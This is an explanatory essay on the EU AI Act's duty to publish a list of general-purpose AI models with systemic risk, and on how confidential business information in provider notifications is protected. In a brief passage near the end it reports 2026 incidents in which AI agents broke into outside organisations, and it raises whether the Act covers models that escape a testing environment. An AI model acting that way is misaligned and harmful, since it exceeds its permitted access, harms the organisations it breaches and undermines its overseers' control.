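# The EU's Public List of AI Models with Systemic Risk and the Confidentiality of What Developers Notify

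## How EU law classifies, lists and protects information about the most advanced AI models

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and it sets stricter rules for riskier uses. Chapter V covers the large models on which companies build such products. It requires a company that develops one of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission must publish a list of those models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. People disagree about how much information the list should give the public, and the Act settles only part of that dispute.

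### General-purpose AI models and systemic risk

The European Commission's published answers to common questions describe a model as a component that becomes part of an AI system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The usual example is the large language models behind chatbots. The legal definition sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rule of thumb. The guidelines are not binding, though the Commission intends to follow them when it enforces the AI Act. A model normally qualifies if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, and if its training compute, the total arithmetic used to train it, exceeds 10²³ floating-point operations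 (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large amount of data typically takes about that much. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took ten times as much compute, because it performs only one narrow task.

The Act calls a company or body a "provider" if it develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose AI models must generally draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for providers of the most advanced models, including notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting serious incidents. These providers must also protect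 the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These further duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. A European Commission question-and-answer page describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Examples in the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency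 requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking, and loss of control over the AI.

### Two routes into the class

A model enters the class automatically if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore changes as the most advanced models improve. Because it is also hard to apply directly, Article 51(2) adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The European Commission may adjust that threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model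 can do. Compute is still a practical measure because it combines model size and the amount of training data into one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily.

The "cumulative" total should include all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. Safety testing and failed experiments whose results the provider discards do not count. When a provider distils a model, meaning that a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, the computation that went into the larger model does not count either. This last exclusion leaves a gap, because a distilled model can acquire much of the larger model's ability while its own total stays below 10²⁵.

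The other route, designation by the Commission under Article 51(1)(b), can close such gaps. The Commission may designate a model as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that first met in 2026. Annex XIII to the Act sets out the criteria. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition of this part of the Act, reproduces the recital that gives examples of them: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's input and output modalities, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. According to the European Commission, autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that drive AI agents. A provider may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

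Further rules on the designation criteria seem unlikely to come soon. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that an internal Commission document had lowered their priority for the year. The Commission can still designate models under the current Annex XIII. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities, the Commission can designate the model and may also fine the provider.

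Designation requires a Commission decision, but classification by capability is automatic. The model belongs to the class, and its provider owes the extra duties, from the moment the model meets the condition. An entry on the list would therefore record a status the model already has, and a provider whose model was missing from the list would still owe the extra duties.

### A notification, step by step

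A provider may have to notify the European Commission about a model before training it. Under Article 52(1), the provider has two weeks from when the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will". Companies plan large training runs and reserve computing capacity well ahead, so they can usually tell in advance whether a run will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the total before the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep tracking its actual and expected use of computation, during training and after release, and notify if the total is going to exceed the threshold. The Commission can thus hold a notification about a model that the public has never heard of, which complicates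 the timing of any listing.

The compulsory part of the notification is short. Where the compute threshold is the trigger, the provider must report its estimate in FLOP to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10²⁵) and explain how it arrived at the figure, including any approximations. The guidelines describe two common methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture, but the provider may use any method whose result it judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The actual compute behind a report of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore be between about 1.6 and 3.0 × 10²⁵, and a model reported at 1.1 × 10²⁵ may actually be below the threshold.

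Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue, with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition for classification. The natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models despite its training compute. To support this, the Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results, and it strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples, data curation, training techniques and expected tool use. A provider that contests classification may therefore give the Commission much more information about its model than one that accepts it.

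The burden of proof lies with the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risks they address, and that the provider should count them towards its duty to mitigate. The passage of time may help, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP should have a better case in late 2026 than in mid-2025.

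Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Filing arguments does not suspend the extra duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk once the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish either decision.

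Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the full guidelines, providers must also use the platform for reassessment requests and serious-incident reports. Companies also use it to submit safety frameworks and model reports under the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code by which providers can show that they comply. A full model report is much more detailed than the compulsory notification.

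### What Article 52(6) requires

The duty to publish is set out only in the last sentence of the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text of the provision. The Commission "shall ensure" that a list of systemic-risk models "is published" and "shall keep that list up to date". This wording is mandatory, whereas elsewhere in the article the Commission "may" designate a model and "may" decide to reassess one. The plain-language summary at the top of the page covers notification, counter-arguments, designation and reassessment, but not the list.

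The duty to publish covers the whole class, including models that entered automatically by capability, because the sentence does not limit it to models that the Commission has designated. The Commission may know little about the automatic entrants beyond what their providers have reported, so listing them raises the question of how much of that information must stay confidential.

Article 52(6) doesn't set a date for first publishing the list or an interval for updating it. Other paragraphs of the article do set time limits, such as two weeks for a notification and six months before a provider may ask for reassessment. The requirement to keep the list "up to date" does imply that the Commission will add new models and remove others once it accepts a provider's arguments or reverses a designation.

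The sentence also doesn't specify what an entry must contain. The list must identify the models, but the provision leaves open whether it should also include the provider's name, the date of classification, the route by which the model was classified or the training compute. EU legislators were more specific about a different publication duty when they amended the AI Act through a second regulation in July 2026. The Act's new Article 75d(4), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the AI Office to publish certain enforcement decisions with the names of the parties, the main content and any penalties. That rule applies to AI systems, not models, and the same regulation left Article 52 unchanged.

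What counts as one entry on the list is open to interpretation. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. Several commercial releases with different names could therefore share an entry if they come from the same run. A customer searching for a product name might not find it unless the Commission added the names under which each model is sold.

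The Commission must publish the list "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect" intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets, in accordance with EU and national law. In EU drafting, "without prejudice to" means that one rule leaves another intact, so the duty to publish and the need to protect these interests both apply. It is unclear what happens when they conflict. The Commission might remove sensitive details from an entry, or it might leave the whole model off the list.

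The wording fits the first of these better. If providers could keep their models off the list by declaring the classification confidential, the list would contain only models whose providers did not object, even though publishing it is mandatory. Leaving a model off temporarily is easier to defend, for example while it is still in training and unannounced. Whether the mere fact of classification can be a trade secret depends on the legal test for trade secrets, which Article 52 does not contain.

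The proviso covers three interests, all of them commercial. It does not mention national security or the integrity of an investigation, so the Commission would have to find authority elsewhere in the Act to withhold an entry on such grounds.

### The general confidentiality rule in Article 78

It would find it in Article 78, the Act's general rule on confidentiality. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify AI systems and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of the information and data they obtain in their work, in a manner that protects five interests in particular:

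- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings;
- information classified under EU or national law.

The protection of trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include exercising freedom of expression and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

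Article 78 also limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must secure this data and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Researchers therefore cannot rely on notifications still being available in ten years. Authorities may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

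Article 78 does not make every notified fact secret. It requires information to be handled in a way that protects the listed interests, so the case for protecting a fact is weak if disclosing it would harm none of them. But these interests are broader than those in Article 52(6), and the words "in particular" suggest that the five listed are not the only ones. A Commission official who wanted to keep a model's name off the public list during an investigation would therefore find considerable support in Article 78, but little in Article 52(6).

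Article 53(7), on the duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 55(3), on the extra duties for systemic-risk models, both require information or documentation obtained under them, including trade secrets, to be treated according to the confidentiality obligations in Article 78. Article 52 has no such paragraph, but Article 78 still covers notifications because it applies by its own terms to whatever the Commission obtains in carrying out its tasks, and receiving notifications is one of them. The European Commission's guidelines also promise confidentiality "in line with Article 78" for data from its supervision and monitoring, without singling out notifications. The missing paragraph is therefore weak evidence that the drafters meant notifications to be more open than other filings. A likelier explanation is that Article 52 already had its own confidentiality clause,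 in the proviso to paragraph 6.

The amendments of July 2026 left the duty to publish and the duty of confidentiality as the legislators wrote them in 2024. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amending regulation, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions. Its list of changes, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, does not include Articles 51 to 55 or Article 78, which contain the two duties.

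### Dates, powers and fines

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. From that day, providers had to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and the Commission could accept or reject their arguments and designate models. According to the Commission's guidelines, providers that were already training such a model for later release, or planning to, had two weeks from 2 August to notify the Commission. The Commission's duty to publish the list began the same day because Article 52(6) is also in Chapter V.

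Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines under Article 101 of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. Smaller providers risk up to €15 million, however little they earn. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's official answer to a common question, describes these powers as a fallback. The AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues", private exchanges with providers about how they assess and reduce risk, which it has held since 2025.

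Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A list published before the 2027 deadline could therefore lack some older models without anyone having broken the law.

The fines apply to providers, and the Act sets no penalty if the Commission fails to publish the list. That leaves the general remedy in Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an action before the EU courts for failure to act. Member states and other EU institutions can bring this action, but private parties can do so only under narrow conditions.

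### Whether the Commission has published the list

As of 6 December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to publish the list began to apply, the Commission does not appear to have published it. Its page for Article 52 reproduces paragraph 6 but links to no list. Its press release on the start of enforcement announced the publication of a different list, of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, and did not mention one for systemic-risk models. News coverage of the Act's first months of enforcement points to no official list either. This evidence is not conclusive, because the Commission's website is very large and the list could be on a page that neither document links to.

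The Commission may have reasons other than neglect for not publishing the list. Article 52(6) sets no deadline, some older models need not comply until 2027, and the Commission may want to agree with each provider on what an entry can contain. It could still publish a short list of undisputed names and add to it later.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under its new powers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 account by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. To send those questions to the right companies, the AI Office must have had a working idea of which providers belong in the class, but the public has no way to check it.

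The Commission has also said little about related facts. It did not say who received those first requests, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed only that they had gone to some developers and not to others, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. On 11 September, after incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations, a Commission spokesman named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with which it was in close contact. The Commission would not comment on which versions of their models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which cites the German technology news site heise. An official list with version names would have provided much of that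 information.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the incidents, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. This uncertainty also affects the public list, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, yet the duty to notify can arise before training begins. The AI Office may therefore already have a notification for a model that exists only in a laboratory, and Article 52(6) does not specify whether that model belongs on the list at that stage or only once customers can use it.

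## The case for an informative public list

Campaigners and researchers have pressed for openness under the AI Act since before it became law, but they seem to have said little about the Article 52(6) list. The case for a list with more than a few names therefore rests partly on arguments they made in related disputes, and partly on the European Parliament's position of June 2023, when a large majority voted for a public register of models far more detailed than anything in the final Act.

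The closest of those disputes concerns high-risk AI systems, the products that the Act regulates most strictly. When a system falls into a high-risk category but its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, Article 49(2) of the 2024 text still requires the provider to enter it in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus. In an open letter, the European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators*, civil-society organisations asked legislators to keep it. Without it, they wrote, the public "will have no way of knowing which providers have exempted themselves", and responsible companies would lose out to rivals that used the exemption freely. The Commission estimated that dropping the requirement would save each company about €100, or two and a half hours of paperwork, according to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain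 AI Act transparency safeguard*.

Much of this carries over to systemic-risk models. A provider can argue under Article 52(2) that its model is an exception, and if the Commission agrees, no one else has to be told. One difference is that the Commission reviews this argument, whereas the provider of a high-risk system exempts itself. But the case for the list is stronger on administrative burden, because the provider has already filed its notification and publication adds little or no paperwork. Any objection must therefore rest on what an entry would reveal.

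A second dispute concerned the Code of Practice. In July 2025 a coalition of civil-society groups and academics complained that the final version limited public transparency (MLex, *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code*, 2025). They wanted the public to see more of the documents in which providers describe how they manage risk, and they argued that the AI Act fully supports this. Those documents are much more sensitive than a list of models, so anyone who accepts the coalition's argument for publishing them should readily accept an informative list. Someone could still support the list without supporting publication of the documents.

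Specialists also tend to favour outside scrutiny. Those surveyed in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) named external scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency as key principles for reducing systemic risk. This expert opinion does not establish how much a list would add to scrutiny in practice, which depends on who would use it.

### Who would use the list

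Companies that build on other firms' models have the most direct interest in an informative list. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that model providers must give these downstream providers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. For most commercial models, that duty applies whether or not the model is classified as having systemic risk. Providers of free and open-source models, however, are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, unless the model has that classification, and the Code of Practice follows the same rule, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* sets out. A small firm that builds a legal-advice tool on a freely downloadable model may therefore be entitled to documentation or not, depending on a classification it cannot look up.

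The classification also matters to firms that modify a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm normally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm doesn't know that figure and cannot estimate it, as is often the case, it should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ if it is not. A firm that uses 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning would therefore take on a provider's duties if the original is an ordinary model, but not if it is a systemic-risk model. The firm can ask the original developer how the model is classified, but the developer may not reply, and a developer that disputes its own classification is not a neutral source.

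Researchers would use the list to decide which models to test. Thorough testing takes time and money, and the list would show which models have developers with a legal duty to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks. An outside team that found a dangerous capability in one of these models could ask whether the developer had found it too. Researchers could also pass their findings to the scientific panel, and the list would show them which models are already classified as having systemic risk and need no alert.

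Researchers who study compliance need to know how many models the rules cover. The European Commission has said that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code of Practice. The names of the signatories are public, but the full set of relevant providers is not, so nobody outside the Commission can work out the proportion or see who is missing. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) shows the same difficulty with the duty to publish training-content summaries, because its researchers had to estimate for themselves how many models lacked one. That duty covers all general-purpose models, so a list of systemic-risk models would not have given them the whole count, but it would have settled the count for the most important models.

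People and firms would also consult the list before complaining. Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives downstream providers a right to complain to the AI Office about an infringement. They must give reasons, describe the facts and identify the provisions they believe the model provider has broken. A downstream provider that suspects poor cybersecurity or a missing risk assessment needs to know whether the duties in Article 55 apply to the model. If it guesses wrong, the complaint fails even if the facts are correct. Other people have no such formal right against model providers, although they can write to the AI Office. Civil-society groups are evidently preparing to take part in enforcement, since a guide for them from the European AI Fund (2024) treats the articles on general-purpose AI separately.

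Business customers have another reason to want clear public information, because the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded reporters of these powers in September 2026, according to Cornelißen. A listing would tell a company that the model behind its product is under the stricter regime, which is worth knowing before signing a long contract. It would not by itself warn of a recall, because the Commission can also use these powers on general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk class.

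Legislators could use the list to check on the Commission. At present, members of the European Parliament cannot see whether it has ever designated a model that a provider failed to notify. If the list left out a model whose developer's own figures put it above the threshold, a member could ask why in a written question. The omission might be justified, for example by the 2027 deadline for older models or a successful argument that the model is an exception. This check is more useful because the Commission, as Bertuzzi reported, decided to give the designation criteria low priority in 2026. If each entry showed how the model came to be classified as having systemic risk, members could also see whether the Commission was using its power of designation at all.

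### From a public register to a one-sentence duty

The European Parliament first proposed something much larger. In the months before its vote, the researchers Sarah Myers West, Alex Hanna, Timnit Gebru and three others argued in a policy brief with more than 50 signatories that large models carry serious risks and must not be exempt from the AI Act, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to a post on the blog of GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

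Parliament's text, published in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, used the term "foundation models" for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Article 28b(2)(g) required every provider of such a model to register it in an EU database, whether the model was offered on its own or inside a product, and even if it was open-source. Article 60 required the database to be freely available to the public and machine-readable, so a researcher could have downloaded and sorted the entries.

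Section C of Annex VIII listed what the provider had to submit and keep up to date, including data sources, computing power and test results. Most of this information still exists under the final Act, but much of it now goes to regulators or business partners.

| What Parliament's register would have shown the public | Where the information goes under the Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details; model's trade name | The Article 52(6) list, for systemic-risk models only; the Act does not say whether an entry names the provider |
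| Data sources | A public training-content summary |
| Capabilities, limitations, foreseeable risks and the measures against them, with reasons for any risk left unmitigated | Capabilities and limitations to downstream providers; risks and measures to the AI Office |
| Computing power, training time and other measures of size | Documentation for the AI Office on request; compute also in the notification |
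| Benchmark performance and results of internal and external tests | Documentation for the AI Office, for systemic-risk models |
| Member states in which the model is available | No equivalent |

Parliament wanted other public sources of information alongside the register. It proposed that the AI Office record and monitor "known instances of large training runs" and report each year on how foundation models were developing and spreading. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to name the underlying foundation model in each product's database entry, so anyone could have traced a recruitment tool to the model inside it. Negotiators dropped both proposals. Parliament also wanted the EU's general law on access to documents to cover the AI Office, and in effect it does, because the Office became part of the Commission, which the law already covers.

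The register was not carefully drafted. Section C cites the wrong paragraph as the source of the duty to register, and the paragraphs of Article 60 on who enters which data mention Sections A and B but not C. Parliament also included no specific exception for trade secrets in the register, although a general confidentiality article elsewhere in the bill would still have bound the authorities. A provider could reasonably have asked how much detail about its data sources and test results it had to publish.

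The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 28 November, contains a compromise that the Council's Presidency put to national governments before the last round of talks. The draft no longer includes a duty to register models. Instead, Article B(5) contains the duty to publish a list, already with its proviso on commercial secrets. Because this draft predates the political agreement, the proviso was not a last-minute addition.

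The Presidency explained the compromise as a merger of two approaches. The Council had wanted to regulate general-purpose AI systems, and Parliament had wanted rules for the underlying models. The Presidency told governments that the result contained "only very limited obligations" and relied on codes of practice. It didn't mention the register, so the reason for dropping it can only be inferred. France, Germany and Italy had that month opposed binding rules for foundation models and favoured codes of conduct, and a detailed public filing for every model would have been hard to reconcile with their position. The narrower class made it possible to keep some obligations while sparing most developers.

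The class then grew. The November draft presumed that a model belonged in it above 10²⁶ FLOP, or once the provider had made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The next version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ and removed the user count as an automatic trigger, though the count remains in Annex XIII as one of the criteria for designation. It did not change the sentence about the list. The final form of that sentence, which the European Commission reproduces, is essentially the same as in the November draft, except that the Commission must "observe" rather than "respect" the protected interests.

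Legislators had a detailed public register in front of them and chose a single sentence that specifies no fields, so nobody can plausibly read the whole of Section C into Article 52(6). But this history does not show that legislators wanted the list to contain only names. Parliament's register covered every foundation model, including those of very small developers. Legislators could drop a heavy duty for all these models and still want useful information about the few most advanced ones.

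### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

The EU already publishes a comparable list under the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online intermediaries. That law places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 33(6) requires the Commission to publish the list of services it has designated and keep it up to date. Article 52(6) of the AI Act is worded so similarly that its drafters probably borrowed the language.

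The AI Act also departs from Article 33(6) of the Digital Services Act, which requires the list to be published in the EU's Official Journal. The AI Act doesn't specify where its list must appear. Article 33(6) also lacks the AI Act's proviso on trade secrets. Officials who apply the Digital Services Act have a general duty of professional secrecy under Article 84, but the sentence requiring the list contains no exception.

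Advocates of an informative list can reasonably argue from the proviso protecting trade secrets that the drafters expected entries to contain more than names. The name of a model that anyone can buy is not a secret, so the proviso would be almost unnecessary if entries held only the names of released models. But providers must notify some models before release, so the proviso may simply protect the names of unannounced products.

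The two laws also deal with different circumstances. Online platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, so the figure that brings a platform under the stricter rules is public before the Commission designates the platform. Training compute is often known only to the provider and the Commission. Every service on the platform list was put there by a Commission decision, whereas most models would enter the AI list through their providers' notifications. These differences may explain why legislators wanted a proviso in only one of the laws, but they don't justify a less complete list of models.

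The platform list has also kept working when companies disputed their designations. The Commission's first designations, in April 2023, covered 19 services, including the German fashion retailer Zalando. Zalando challenged its designation in the EU's General Court, arguing that the Commission had counted its users wrongly. It stayed on the list during the case, which the court dismissed in September 2025. Anyone could follow the argument and its outcome, and other online shops could judge how the same reasoning would apply to them.

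### What an entry could contain

Nobody seems to have published a sample entry for the Article 52(6) list. The uses described above suggest six items for one: the model's name, its provider, the date, how it entered the class, a range for its training compute, and the outcome of any challenge. This is far less than Parliament wanted in 2023, and it leaves out data sources, test results and descriptions of risk.

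Because one training run can lead to several products, an entry would need to list every name under which the provider sells the model. The provider's own name matters to complainants, who must identify the provider, and to companies that buy access through a cloud service and may not know which legal entity provides the model.

The list would be more useful if it gave two dates for each model rather than one. The first is the day the model met the condition for classification, which is when the provider's extra duties begin. The second is the day the Commission added it to the list. A long gap between them might point to a late notification, a dispute or a slow Commission, and a legislator could ask which it was.

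An entry could state whether the model was classified based on the compute threshold, other evidence of its capabilities, or designation by the Commission. For a designated model, the Commission could add the main criteria it relied on, such as autonomy or the number of business users. Providers of similar models would then have some idea of whether theirs might be designated too, which is hard to tell from Annex XIII alone.

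The compute band is the most ambitious of the six because it could reveal information the provider may never have disclosed. Publishing a band rather than an exact figure is meant to limit how much is revealed. The Commission could, for example, separate models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP from those above 10²⁶. Narrower bands would probably add little, since the reported figures only have to be accurate to within 30%. Even a broad band would help a firm that wants to modify a model and needs a rough estimate of the one-third cut-off. It would also show which models are far above the threshold and therefore unlikely to leave the class.

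If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments against classification, the model's entry on the list can record that, but if it accepts them, the model leaves the class and has no entry. Yet outsiders have most reason to examine the accepted arguments, just as the signatories of the letter on high-risk systems wanted to know who had exempted themselves. The Commission could solve this by publishing a separate note of the models it had released from the class, with a sentence of explanation for each. Article 52(6) doesn't require such a note, so publication would be the Commission's choice, and providers could object that it goes beyond what the legislators agreed.

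### Would a list of famous names tell anyone anything?

A sceptic might answer that everyone knows which companies make the most advanced models. The European Commission wrote in its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that "a handful of companies" develop the models in this class. The sceptic would be partly right, since most readers would probably recognise most of the developers on the first published list.

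The law classifies models, but the public mostly knows the names of companies. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of developers of "AI models with systemic risks and foundation models". That phrase covers two groups with different duties, so a reader could not tell which of the five companies had a model in the more strictly regulated group. Large developers also offer small models, so knowing the developer isn't enough to tell whether a particular model is in that group.

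Models released on the same day under the same family name can fall on different sides of the threshold, as Meta's Llama 3.1 models did in July 2024. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. By Meta's figures, the largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. The version with 70 billion parameters was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat below it, so the presumption applies only to the larger of the two.

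DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a harder case. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet the model rivalled the leading American ones of its day on many benchmarks. It belonged in the class only if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models or the Commission chose to designate it, and informed people could disagree about both. DeepSeek's fame does not settle that disagreement, but an official list would show what the Commission had decided, once the law required these older models to comply.

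The class may come to include more models from lesser-known developers. In 2024 the Commission cited an estimate that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said the group of companies involved could change. As hardware and methods improve, the same amount of computation costs less, so companies little known outside the industry can afford it. The Commission may also change the threshold, which it describes as under review. Even a well-informed customer would then have to work out again which models were in the class.

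The objection is also no reason for the Commission to withhold the names of models already on sale. Publishing names that are common knowledge would do providers almost no harm, and publishing any that are not would tell the public something new. The real disagreement is over unreleased models and the other details in an entry.

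## The case for keeping notified information confidential

Developers and their trade associations have argued for secrecy mostly in disputes about what firms must tell regulators and outside evaluators, and seem to have said little about the Article 52(6) list itself. They objected to drafts of the Code of Practice in early 2025, to the planned guidelines that June and, in April 2026, to the Commission's draft rules for inspecting models. They argued that rivals could copy their methods, attackers could exploit technical details, copyright holders could sue over training data, and firms would cooperate less with evaluators who published what they found. The strength of each argument depends on the information it covers, and a good reason to withhold source code may give little reason to withhold a model's name.

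Some of the frankest statements are in papers that companies sent to German ministries and later entered in the German parliament's public lobbying register. One, a joint paper by model providers called *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is marked "CONFIDENTIAL". Google's German subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to its register entry, Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). The paper's main complaint about technical documentation appears word for word in Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which Microsoft had sent to the economy ministry two weeks earlier, according to Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The companies therefore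 probably coordinated their objections.

### How developers stopped publishing training details

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and its training compute, about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to give further technical details to selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

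OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list of omissions, so the report doesn't show which one mattered for which fact. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that he expected safety to become more important as models improved. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the company's entry in an index of developers' transparency, still quoted OpenAI's sentence to explain a missing item, although it gave GPT-4 a point for what OpenAI had disclosed about data curation.

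By 2025, leading developers were publishing much longer documents about their models, usually called system cards, but these dealt mainly with safety. The cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 report many tests of dangerous capabilities and describe the sources of training data in general terms, but neither gives a parameter count or a figure for training compute. Meta and DeepSeek published the parameter and token counts of the models discussed earlier. They had less to protect, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Their example still shows that withholding these numbers is a commercial choice, and that some firms able to train very capable models have chosen to publish them.

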